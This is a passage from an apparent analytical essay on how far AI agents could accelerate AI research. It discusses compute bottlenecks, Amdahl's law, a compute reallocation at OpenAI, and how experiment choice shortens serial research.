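When *r* is close to zero, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. When *r* is −1 and computing power stays at 1, it becomes 1/((1 − a) + a/L), which is Amdahl's law with computing as the part that can't go faster. In that case, if *a* is 0.55, algorithmic progress can become at most about 2.2 times as fast, however many agents a lab has. Greenblatt leans towards his own version for gains of up to about thirtyfold and is unsure beyond that. Two people who agree about what agents can do today could therefore still disagree widely about what a million of them would achieve.

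OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models grew by 17.2% and used about 85% of the freed computing power. If labour had been the main constraint, many of those chips would probably have sat idle for a while.

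Agents can help labs run more experiments on the same compute by making code more efficient. In Anthropic's test, Claude sped up a small training program about 52-fold, which shows how wasteful unoptimised code can be. Labs have presumably already put far more work into optimising their main training code, so the savings there should be smaller.

More chips don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose a line of research takes six rounds, each with a day of planning and analysis followed by a week of computing, for a total of 48 days. If agents cut each day of human work to an hour, the research still takes a little over 42 days, a speedup of only 1.14 times.

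Agents would help much more if they picked better experiments. If they could reach the same answer in three rounds, the work would take about 21 days, 2.3 times as fast. Good researchers already save time this way, which is why taste matters even when computing is the bottleneck. Counts of experiments per researcher, such as OpenAI's, would be a poor way to detect this kind of progress, because a lab whose agents chose well might run fewer experiments.
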